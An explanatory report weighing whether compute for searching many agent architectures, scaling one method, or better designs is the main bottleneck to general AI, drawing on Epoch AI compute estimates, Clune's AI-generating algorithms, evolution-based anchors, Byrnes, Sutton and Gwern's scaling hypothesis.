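# Is compute for training many agent architectures the main bottleneck to general AI?

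## What the question means

One view is that the main obstacle to general AI is a shortage of computing power for training many different designs of AI agent. On this view, developers with enough computing power could train a very large number of designs, keep those that do best on a broad set of tasks, and arrive at a general agent without knowing beforehand which design was right. A second view is that a good enough method already exists, and the computing power should instead go into making one system larger and training it for longer. A third view is that something other than computing power is scarcest, and that better designs and systems that learn more from less experience would bring general agents sooner than more hardware would.

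All three views accept that computing power matters. They differ over what to spend it on, and over whether something else runs out first.

### Agents and their architecture

An agent is a system that observes and acts over many steps, and succeeds or fails by the results. A program that labels a photograph gives one answer, but an agent that books a trip has to read a web page, click, notice what changed, and try something else if the flight has sold out. Errors add up over these steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time.

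Most current agents are built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. An agent's architecture is its design, as opposed to the values of its parameters. The architecture can vary at three levels.

The smallest level is the components inside a network. An activation function, for example, is a simple rule applied to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. One common rule leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a rule, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. An attention block is a bigger component that calculates, for each word in a text, how much weight to give to the other words. This lets the network connect a pronoun such as "it" to the noun it stands for.

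At the next level up, designers decide which components the whole network contains, how many, and in what order. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, alternates attention blocks with simpler layers. A designer might use forty wide layers or a hundred narrow ones, or might add a separate network that turns camera images into numbers the language network can use.

The third level is the arrangement of models, memory and tools. A coding agent might consist of one language model that breaks a job into steps, another that writes the code, a file of notes that both can reread, and a tool that runs the code and returns the error messages. The program that connects these parts is called the scaffold, though people who test agents usually call theirs a harness.

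"Training many architectures" can take a modest or an enormous amount of compute, depending on which of these levels changes. A new scaffold can work with an existing model, so a developer may know within hours or days whether it helps. A new activation function or layout of layers usually means training a network from scratch, because the old parameters were fitted to the old design. Developers therefore try such changes on small networks first and hope that the ranking of designs holds for large ones.

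### Training, reinforcement learning and FLOP

A training run is the process that sets a network's parameters. A language model's parameters start at random values. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, points out that the individual calculations are surprisingly simple. Training is expensive because there are so many of them.

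Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated or real task setting that supplies observations and rewards, and the training program makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Suppose an agent makes sixteen attempts to fix a bug in a program. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 to the four attempts that work and 0 to the rest, and the update raises the probability of the steps in those four attempts at the expense of the others. Nobody has to show the agent a correct fix, but a single reward at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which steps produced it, so the agent may need many attempts. An agent's data efficiency describes how few attempts it needs to learn.

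"Compute" here means the total amount of calculation. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* also explains FLOPS, a similar-looking abbreviation that means operations per second and so measures speed. Developers also measure compute in GPU-hours, the hours of running time on GPUs, which are the chips that do most of the calculation. A common reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022.

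GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates how the two units relate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 GPUs of an older type for 90 to 100 days. The usual estimate of the total computation is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 21 followed by 24 zeros. Dividing that total by the number of GPUs and the seconds they ran gives about a hundred trillion useful operations per second for each GPU.

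### How large the largest runs are

Much of what outsiders know about the size of training runs comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI development. If a company publishes a model's number of parameters and amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long training took, Epoch AI calculates the compute from those. If the company publishes neither pair of figures, Epoch AI may estimate the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so small differences between such estimates mean little.

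| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Internazionale |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | Internazionale |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI estimates, from rather vague company statements, that the run took about 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, is about twice as large and is also an outside estimate. OpenAI has said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra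 debuts* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Individual companies can depart from this trend. For example, estimated training compute rose nearly fiftyfold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or about threefold a year.

### Final runs and experiments

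These totals cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Researchers first run a long series of trials, many of them small, to test changes to the architecture, data or training method and to check that a plan will work at full scale. The compute used for these trials is experiment compute. Debates about bottlenecks often conflate it with compute for the final run, even though scaling up one method mainly requires a larger final run and searching among designs requires more trials.

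Companies already spend much more on the work that precedes the final training run than on the run itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which the final runs of released models took 9.6%. Its estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, are 22.6% and 12.3%. None of these shares is precise. The OpenAI total comes from investor documents from September 2024, which, Epoch AI notes, included projections for the last months of the year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about a single family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it.

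The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. A chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or waiting, and experiments involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging than a final run does. For example, on the type of chip that Denain and Wu assume, a run of GPT-4's size would take about 17 million GPU-hours if the chips reached 35% of their top speed, and about 39 million at 15%.

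Spending outside the final training run includes generating artificial training data, basic research, and training models that are never released, as well as searching for better architectures. So the spending figures show only that these three companies spend more on finding out what to run, in a broad sense, than on running it. They don't show how much of the money went into comparing designs, or whether twice as many comparisons would have produced a better model.

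An AI company has to divide its chips among final training runs, experiments and serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In the Transformer article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. He thought using that many for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", partly because the company needed chips for experiments. That constraint had loosened by December 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

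A company can also change the share of compute it uses for final training runs from one model to the next, so compute for final runs can fall while the total rises. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's development as a whole had probably used more.

Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, a search through a thousand candidate architectures of that size would occupy the whole site for more than three and a half years. Candidates of Astra's size would each require nearly fifty times as much compute. A search through a thousand candidates is therefore feasible only if they are small or if far more compute becomes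 available.

### Bottlenecks, and what "general" means

In this report, a bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most if the other inputs stayed the same. It isn't necessarily the most expensive input or the one that people in the field complain about most, and it can change quickly.

Suppose a company wants an agent that can handle any office's paperwork. Each month its researchers think of 25 design changes that seem worth trying, but its chips can train and test only 10. Its simulated offices, used for training and scoring, are varied enough to tell real improvements from lucky ones among about 40 candidates. Compute is the bottleneck because it limits the company to fewer trials than its ideas or simulated offices would allow, and hiring another researcher would only add to the untested ideas.

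The company now rents ten times as many chips, enough to run 100 trials a month. It has only 25 ideas, so most of the new chips stand idle and ideas have become the bottleneck. It then uses a program to propose 200 variants a month. The chips can test 100 of them, but after about the fortieth the scores become unreliable, because some variants score highest only by suiting the quirks of the simulated offices. Tasks are now the bottleneck, since more chips or more variants would yield agents that score higher but do no better in a real office.

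Real inputs can substitute for each other more easily than these can. A company with spare chips can try random variations while it waits for a good idea, and a good idea can reduce the number of chips it needs. The three views differ on how far compute and ideas can replace each other. The main bottleneck may also differ between organizations. It could be compute for a university group with eight GPUs and something else for a company with the equivalent of a million.

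In this report, an agent is "general" if it does well on tasks outside its training. An agent that has practised in five hundred simulated offices and handles all of them well is broadly skilled, but testing its generality requires an office it has not seen or, better, a hospital or a shipyard. Some people would instead call an agent general once it passed a large and varied exam that half of all humans would fail, which is a reasonable test as long as the training did not include the questions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence and, as Axios reported, left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The launch could not establish whether Astra is general in this report's sense, because that depends on how it does at tasks unlike those in its training.

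## The case for searching many architectures with massive compute

People who favour a large search think a general agent may be too complicated to design by hand. It could have dozens of parts that affect one another in ways its designers cannot predict. Developers might still find a working design by trial and error, much as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing about genes.

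### How the search would work

According to a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, such a search would start with a benchmark, a set of tasks so large and varied that any agent that did well on it would count as general. The commenter wanted the tasks to use vision, sound, text and proprioception, which is a robot's sense of where its limbs are. Most of the points would go to success on unfamiliar tasks. An agent that had practised 100 games and then played a 101st well on its first try would score far higher than one that had mastered only the 100. An agent that had handled fine wire with a robot arm and passed an electronics exam would earn extra points if it could then build a working circuit on its first try.

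Developers would also need a standard file format for describing architectures. Each file would list an agent's modules, such as an image network, a language model and a planner, and specify where each module's output goes. Changing one line could send the image network's output straight to the planner. They would add modules from as many published AI papers as they could to this framework, so the files could describe a wide range of designs.

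The search would then run in rounds:

1. An agent trained with RL fills in a batch of files, each describing a different architecture.
2. The system builds these candidates and trains them.
3. It scores them on the benchmark, including tasks that they did not meet in training.
4. It keeps several high scorers that differ as much as possible from one another, and these winners propose the next batch.

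Keeping a varied set of winners stops the search from settling too early on versions of one design. Later, the developers would add a benchmark task in which an agent fills in a file describing a better agent. The search would then favour agents that are good at designing agents.

The commenter listed three obstacles, only one of which is a shortage of compute. Building a good benchmark would take a lot of human work, and so would building the framework and stocking it with modules. Training each candidate would take a lot of compute, because a candidate made of several large networks would probably be bigger than any existing model.

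Another participant was sceptical, because teams had already spent about a decade training agents on many games without producing a general player. The commenter replied that those attempts had been far too small to count, and that only three companies had been able to afford full-scale experiments and had run at most ten in total. That may be right, but it would only show that the idea hasn't been tested.

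### What a million candidates would cost

The search might produce a million full-size models that failed before it succeeded, according to a comment on the same forum. Suppose each model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half of what GPT-4 took. A million would take 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4's final run. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, that would come to nearly $10 trillion.

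Most of that compute would go to designs that a much smaller test might have ruled out. A developer could instead train all million candidates with 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about half of GPT-1's training compute, keep the best tenth, retrain those with ten times as much compute, and repeat. Each round would therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP. In the seventh round, the one remaining candidate would train with the full 10²⁵ FLOP. All seven rounds would use 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute for Grok 4's training run.

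In general, if N candidates start with c FLOP each and the full size is C, the total is N × c × (1 + log₁₀(C/c)). The cost therefore depends mainly on c, the smallest amount of training that shows which designs are promising. For a million candidates and a full size of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Compute per candidate in the first round (FLOP) | Rounds | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
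| 10¹⁹ | 7 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 |
| 10²¹ | 5 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| 10²³ | 3 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 600 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 10³¹ | 20,000 |

The version that uses the least compute works only if the designs that rank highest when small also rank highest when large. Even modest ranking errors compound, because the design that would be best at full size has to survive six cuts. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each cut, independently of the others, it would reach the last round about 53% of the time. At 70%, it would get there about 12% of the time.

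How well small experiments predict large ones matters for all AI research, but small experiments are harder to learn from when the goal is generality. An agent trained with half of GPT-1's compute would probably fail nearly every unfamiliar task in the benchmark. If almost all the candidates scored close to zero, their ranking would be mostly luck. The developers would need an easier test for small agents, and would have to hope that the designs that did best on it were the ones that would become general with more compute.

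Other features of the proposal could reduce the compute needed. Many candidates would differ only in how they connected their modules, so they could share modules that the developers had already trained. Breeding would also help. Ten rounds of 100,000 candidates would take as much compute as one round of a million, but the later rounds would start from better designs. The rounds would have to run one after another, though, so the search would take longer.

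### AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) makes a more developed case for this kind of search. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, starts from something simple and learns by itself how to produce general AI. Clune contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, which most researchers were following. There, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and someone eventually has to combine them.

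He thinks people underestimate the work of combining the building blocks. He lists more than fifty possible ones, such as attention, external memory and planning algorithms, and calls the list very partial. A block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, so researchers cannot simply pick the best version of each. Just deciding whether to include each of fifty blocks gives about 10¹⁵ combinations. The successful combinations he cites have roughly six to thirteen blocks. He also doubts that small teams, who earn their reputations by publishing a few papers a year, would take on a job he compares to the Apollo programme.

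The number of combinations alone is not a reason to prefer automated search, which would face the same 10¹⁵. Clune relies more on the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to write recognition programs by hand. They then designed features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute to let networks learn the whole task, and the results were better. Clune expects the same thing to happen to the design of learning systems.

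An AI-GA would automate three things, which he calls pillars: the agent's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it learns. Researchers had already done a lot of work on architecture search. To automate the learning algorithm, they use two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a new task. The outer loop then changes the agent so that it will learn the next task faster. A method called MAML, for example, looks for starting parameters that let an agent learn any task in a family of related tasks with a few ordinary training steps.

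The outer loop is slow and uses a lot of compute, but the agent it produces may learn quickly. Evolution took an immense number of lives to produce the human brain, but a person can learn a new game in an afternoon. Clune therefore treats heavy use of compute as a way to achieve data efficiency rather than an alternative to it. He wants to use the compute once, in the outer loop, to produce agents that need little experience afterwards.

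He considers the environments the hardest of the three and the least studied. An agent that practises Go against itself can become extremely good at it but will never learn to drive. POET, a program by Clune and colleagues, keeps making new environments, which are obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It copies an existing course, changes it slightly, and keeps the new version if it is neither too hard for all the current robots nor too easy for any of them. The best robot from the other courses then starts training on it. Often a robot was stuck with a poor way of crossing its course until one from another course replaced it and eventually did much better. But POET's courses varied only in their hills, gaps and obstacles, so it could not have produced a general agent.

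Clune doubts that a search for general AI should reward general intelligence directly, as the LessWrong proposal suggests. One problem is that the score gives no guidance early on. In an example he borrows from two other researchers, bacteria are bred for their performance on IQ tests, and every score is the same until their descendants are about as clever as a child. The score can also steer the search in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune would prefer a search that produces more and more varied challenges, along with agents that can solve them, and expects a general agent to appear among them eventually. Nobody would have to define general intelligence in advance, but it would be harder to tell whether the search was getting closer.

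Clune thought that an AI-GA would probably produce general AI before the manual path did, though he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near and middle term, partly because it uses compute more efficiently. He wrote that he would be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more compute became available overnight, which is close to saying that compute is the bottleneck for this approach. He also allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks. Progress since then fits that possibility rather well. Most language models still use the transformer, which people designed, and they have improved greatly without either an AI-GA or an Apollo-style project to assemble many building blocks.

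### The argument from evolution

Clune's other main argument is that evolution has already produced general intelligence by search. Natural selection works without foresight, yet it led from very simple organisms to the human brain. In his view, this makes search the only approach that is certain to work. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and developers need a search that works with far less.

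*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares several estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One estimate is based on the computation evolution used, counted as the total in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 200 trillion times the compute used in Grok 4's run and ten billion times that of the search through a million full-size candidates.

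Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She gave 5% to another estimate, which counted the computation in one human brain from birth to the age of 32 and which she adjusted to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The first estimate is ten trillion times larger because it includes evolution's search for a brain that learns well, which a child already has. A developer who had an equally good learning algorithm could skip most of that search. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to estimates in between, based on scaling up the kinds of neural network that existed in 2020.

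These numbers were meant as rough estimates, and Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that they were "very much in flux". They produced a forecast that general AI would arrive around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* otherwise praises the report but says this forecast no longer seems plausible. If general AI arrives much earlier, its developers will have built it with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute.

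Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar calculation from the number of insects. They took 10¹⁹ insects, gave each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of those neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. Over the year, that makes roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. They concluded that even another century of hardware progress at the usual pace would not be enough.

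A search by engineers could be much more efficient than evolution, which was not directed at intelligence. Much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of compute, and they saw no good way to narrow this down. Saving ten orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³¹, enough for a million full-size candidates, while saving 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, far less than GPT-1 took. This range is too wide to show whether developers have enough compute for the search.

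It is also risky to infer from human existence that evolution produces intelligence easily. Suppose that intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Those beings would still find that evolution had produced them, just as humans do. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence didn't evolve. If intelligence is that rare, a developer who copied evolution might have to simulate an enormous number of planets to get one success.

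Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. They illustrate it with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people would be if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number then cancels that effect, and the odds end up even.

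SIA strongly favours the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. SSA does not, since every intelligent species comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Anyone who accepts only SSA needs evidence that observers would not be certain to find, such as intelligence in other animals that evolved separately from ours. Octopuses evolved good memories and tool use, though their last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from humans. This makes it less likely that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals took extraordinary luck. However, neurons might still have been a lucky accident, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. The step from a crow's intelligence to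 a human's might also have been a lucky accident, since it has happened only once.

The timing of human evolution also gives some evidence about how improbable intelligence was. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If intelligence had required a long series of very improbable steps, the last of them would probably have come much closer to the end of that period. In one model that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. They conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not refute it. The argument is still a reasonable one for thinking that a large enough search would work, but developers also want to know whether there is a quicker way.

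### Would a search do the designing?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes accepts that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will use automated searches to choose settings such as the number of layers in a network. But he expects people to design the learning algorithm, because they have designed all the well-known ones so far. For example, AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft, was trained with many different techniques, all written by people except perhaps for the values of some settings. He also notes that engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and testing their ideas, rather than by breeding thousands of generations of machines.

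Byrnes thinks this pattern makes sense because automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks has to deal with countless shapes and colours, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks on a supercomputer to test once, and it rests on a few fairly simple principles that people can discover.

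Slow tests also limit how much information a search can gather. Byrnes expects that an early general learner would need at least weeks or months to build an understanding of the world from nothing. A search that had to wait that long for each result might collect only dozens of bits of information, each enough to settle one yes-or-no choice. Picking a single winner from a million candidates tested side by side settles only about 20 such choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If an architecture involved hundreds of these choices, the search would need many rounds, or people would have to make most of the choices beforehand. Researchers who study why particular candidates failed can learn much more from the same tests.

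Byrnes adds that an agent from an unrestricted search would probably run slowly. If the agent needed to sort lists but the search could build it only from ordinary network layers, it might sort them with huge numbers of matrix multiplications, when a few lines of normal code would be far faster on the same chip. He thinks this could make the agent several orders of magnitude slower, and the search itself would also take compute.

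The LessWrong proposal avoids some of these problems because its modules come from published papers. People have already designed them and can write efficient code for them, so the search would mainly choose modules and connect them. That is closer to the tuning Byrnes considers plausible than to evolution, although a file that can describe any combination of modules leaves far more to decide than the number of layers. Starting from human designs also helps explain how the search might succeed with a ten-billionth of evolution's compute.

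GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, complicates Byrnes's argument because it could learn to some extent from the text in front of it, though nobody had programmed it to do so. He doesn't count this as an automated search discovering the right kind of learning algorithm, because he doubts that such learning is enough for general AI, but he admits that this is probably one of the weaker points in his argument. Still, GPT-3 acquired the ability through ordinary training of one human-designed architecture, so it is better evidence for scaling up a single method than for comparing many.

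### Compute, talent and the rarity of good designs

Compute might also make up for a lack of talent. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant expected a brute-force search to take even longer than ordinary research without a clear direction. The other thought such a search would let less gifted developers with plenty of GPUs reach general AI, though probably not first. They nearly agreed that the group with the highest product of insight and compute would win.

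Suppose one in 100 of an expert group's designs is a real improvement, and one in 10,000 of a weaker group's. The weaker group can keep up by testing a hundred times as many designs. It might manage that with small networks, but at 10²⁵ FLOP per test it would need more compute than any company has. Extra chips also wouldn't help a group whose designs had no chance of working. The largest AI companies have both expert researchers and a lot of compute, so they would gain from a blind search only if it did better than their own researchers could with the same chips.

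The value of a search also depends on what fraction of possible designs would work. If one in ten billion works, a million random candidates have only a one-in-10,000 chance of including one that does. If one in a million works, the chance is about 63%. If one in a thousand works, a developer will need about a thousand candidates on average, and most of a million-candidate search would be wasted. Breeding new candidates from the best ones can improve these odds if designs that nearly work can lead to ones that do.

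Two LessWrong users disagreed about whether they can. One argued that near-misses are always much more common than complete successes. A thousand settings with ten options each give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, of which only one is the best but many come close. A $100 million search should therefore find an almost general agent before a $1 billion search finds a fully general one. The other user replied that a search that improves designs in small steps can get stuck on a near-miss that no small step will improve, so a search with ten times the budget might suddenly succeed where the smaller one had stalled. If progress is gradual, developers could use small searches to judge whether a larger one was worth the money, but those results would be much less informative if progress comes in jumps.

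Working designs may also be very common. The comment that mentioned a million failures raised the possibility that any architecture with a few essential parts would pass the benchmark, given enough training compute. In that case, a developer could pick one sensible design and spend the compute on making it bigger.

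## The case for scaling up one general method

If many designs would work at a large enough scale, compute is still the bottleneck, but it is better used to scale up one design than to search among many.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. During a single project a team's compute is roughly fixed, so adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. A few years later the team could have far more compute, and the built-in knowledge often makes that compute harder to use.

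In 1997 a chess program that searched through enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game instead. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, a US military research agency, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton's last example is computer vision, which Clune also uses.

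Sutton concludes that search and learning seem to keep improving however much compute they get. He mostly uses "search" to mean looking through possible moves or solutions, as a chess program does, so he isn't specifically recommending a search through architectures. He wants developers to build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would fit that description, and a single large network might too.

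He doesn't claim that every general method will work with enough compute. In an interview for IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said that more computing power is useful but not the core of intelligence. He also accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term.

People also had to design the winning methods. The chess program used special hardware and software. Image networks rely on convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for each position. This builds in human knowledge about images, though of a very general kind. The history therefore favours simple designs that scale well, but people still have to find them.

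Sutton also chose his examples after he knew which methods had won. A fairer test would take all the general methods available in, say, 1990 and count how many improved greatly with more compute. In his own field, reinforcement learning, agents learned to play Go and StarCraft extremely well from simulated experience, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that such agents never moved from simulations to open-ended real problems. Language models trained on human writing became much more general. Sutton can reply that methods based on human knowledge win only for a while, but he gives no date by which they should lose, which makes his claim hard to refute. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and might not hold for the next 70 years (transcript in Patel, *Richard Sutton*, 2025).

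### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the writer Gwern Branwen (2020), makes a stronger claim about neural networks. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen contrasts this with a weak form, which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind. In the weak form, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much like copying a mammal's brain one module at a time, and then make each piece large.

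His main evidence was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the GPT-2 model he compared it with. Nobody had programmed GPT-3 to learn from its prompt, but it could do so for tasks as varied as arithmetic and unscrambling anagrams.

Branwen explains this by what a model must learn to predict text well. He measures its errors in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rarer and harder to fix. A model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name has an error less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses. People get down to about 0.7 bits. Branwen argues that a model can eliminate the last few tenths of a bit only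 by learning things like who in a story is still alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and where an argument is heading.

A network can also reduce its errors by memorising. It could store the answers to tens of thousands of sums, but the internet contains too many to store, so learning to add eventually takes up less of the network. Branwen argues that a large network has room for many competing partial solutions, and that varied data eliminates those that only memorise. Varied data also favours a general way of learning tasks over a separate method for each. He cites a similar pattern in video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually, but agents trained on thousands began to handle new ones.

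Sutton disagrees about where this ability comes from. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, favours solutions that carry over to new situations. When a network does generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept changing the design until it did. If he is right, today's large networks are already the result of a long search by people. Branwen himself says the reasons large networks generalise are heavily debated.

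The improvement in prediction is easier to measure. Branwen uses a scaling law fitted to OpenAI's models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, so a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach about 1.24. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at that loss. Branwen wrote that he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

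He thinks that even recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, would probably have worked with enough compute and data, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Efficiency still matters a lot when compute is scarce, since using an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute is like having ten times as many chips.

### Capability as total compute

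In a forecast posted online in 2022, a forecaster proposed that capability depends mainly on total training compute, for "sufficiently flexible and efficient" architectures and learning algorithms. The forecaster summarized this scaling view with the formula P = CT, where P is total training compute, C is the number of operations in each training step, and T is the number of steps.

The formula also applies to animals, if growing up counts as a training run. A honeybee has about 10⁹ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each performs 100 operations a second for the roughly 10⁶ seconds a bee takes to mature, the total is 10¹⁷ operations. For a person, the forecaster assumed the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second on current chips for about 30 years, or 10²⁵ in all.

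| System | Estimated P (operations) | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | Getting around and finding food |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunting and play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Using tools and planning |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10²⁸ | None |

The forecaster extended the trend in training compute to estimate that AI would match people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Sutton was more cautious in the IBM interview, where he gave human-level AI a 25% chance within five years and a 50% chance within fifteen.

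The last row of the table shows why the formula needs its condition about architectures. Between 2018 and 2022, the computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum did about 5,000 times as many operations as a human brain does in 30 years, but learned nothing because they weren't running a learning algorithm. That case is easy to exclude, but if a huge neural network performed poorly, a supporter of the formula could say that its architecture wasn't flexible or efficient enough. The formula is hard to test unless someone can judge the architecture beforehand. The forecaster also took the examples from successful systems, which leaves out any project that used a lot of compute and achieved little.

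Human evolution gives the model some support. The human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, and evolution had little time to add major new parts after our ancestors split from other apes. The long-finned pilot whale fits less well, because it has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. The forecaster replies that the whale matures faster and that the open ocean offers little chance to use tools. That may be right, but then what an animal can learn from its surroundings also matters, and P doesn't include that.

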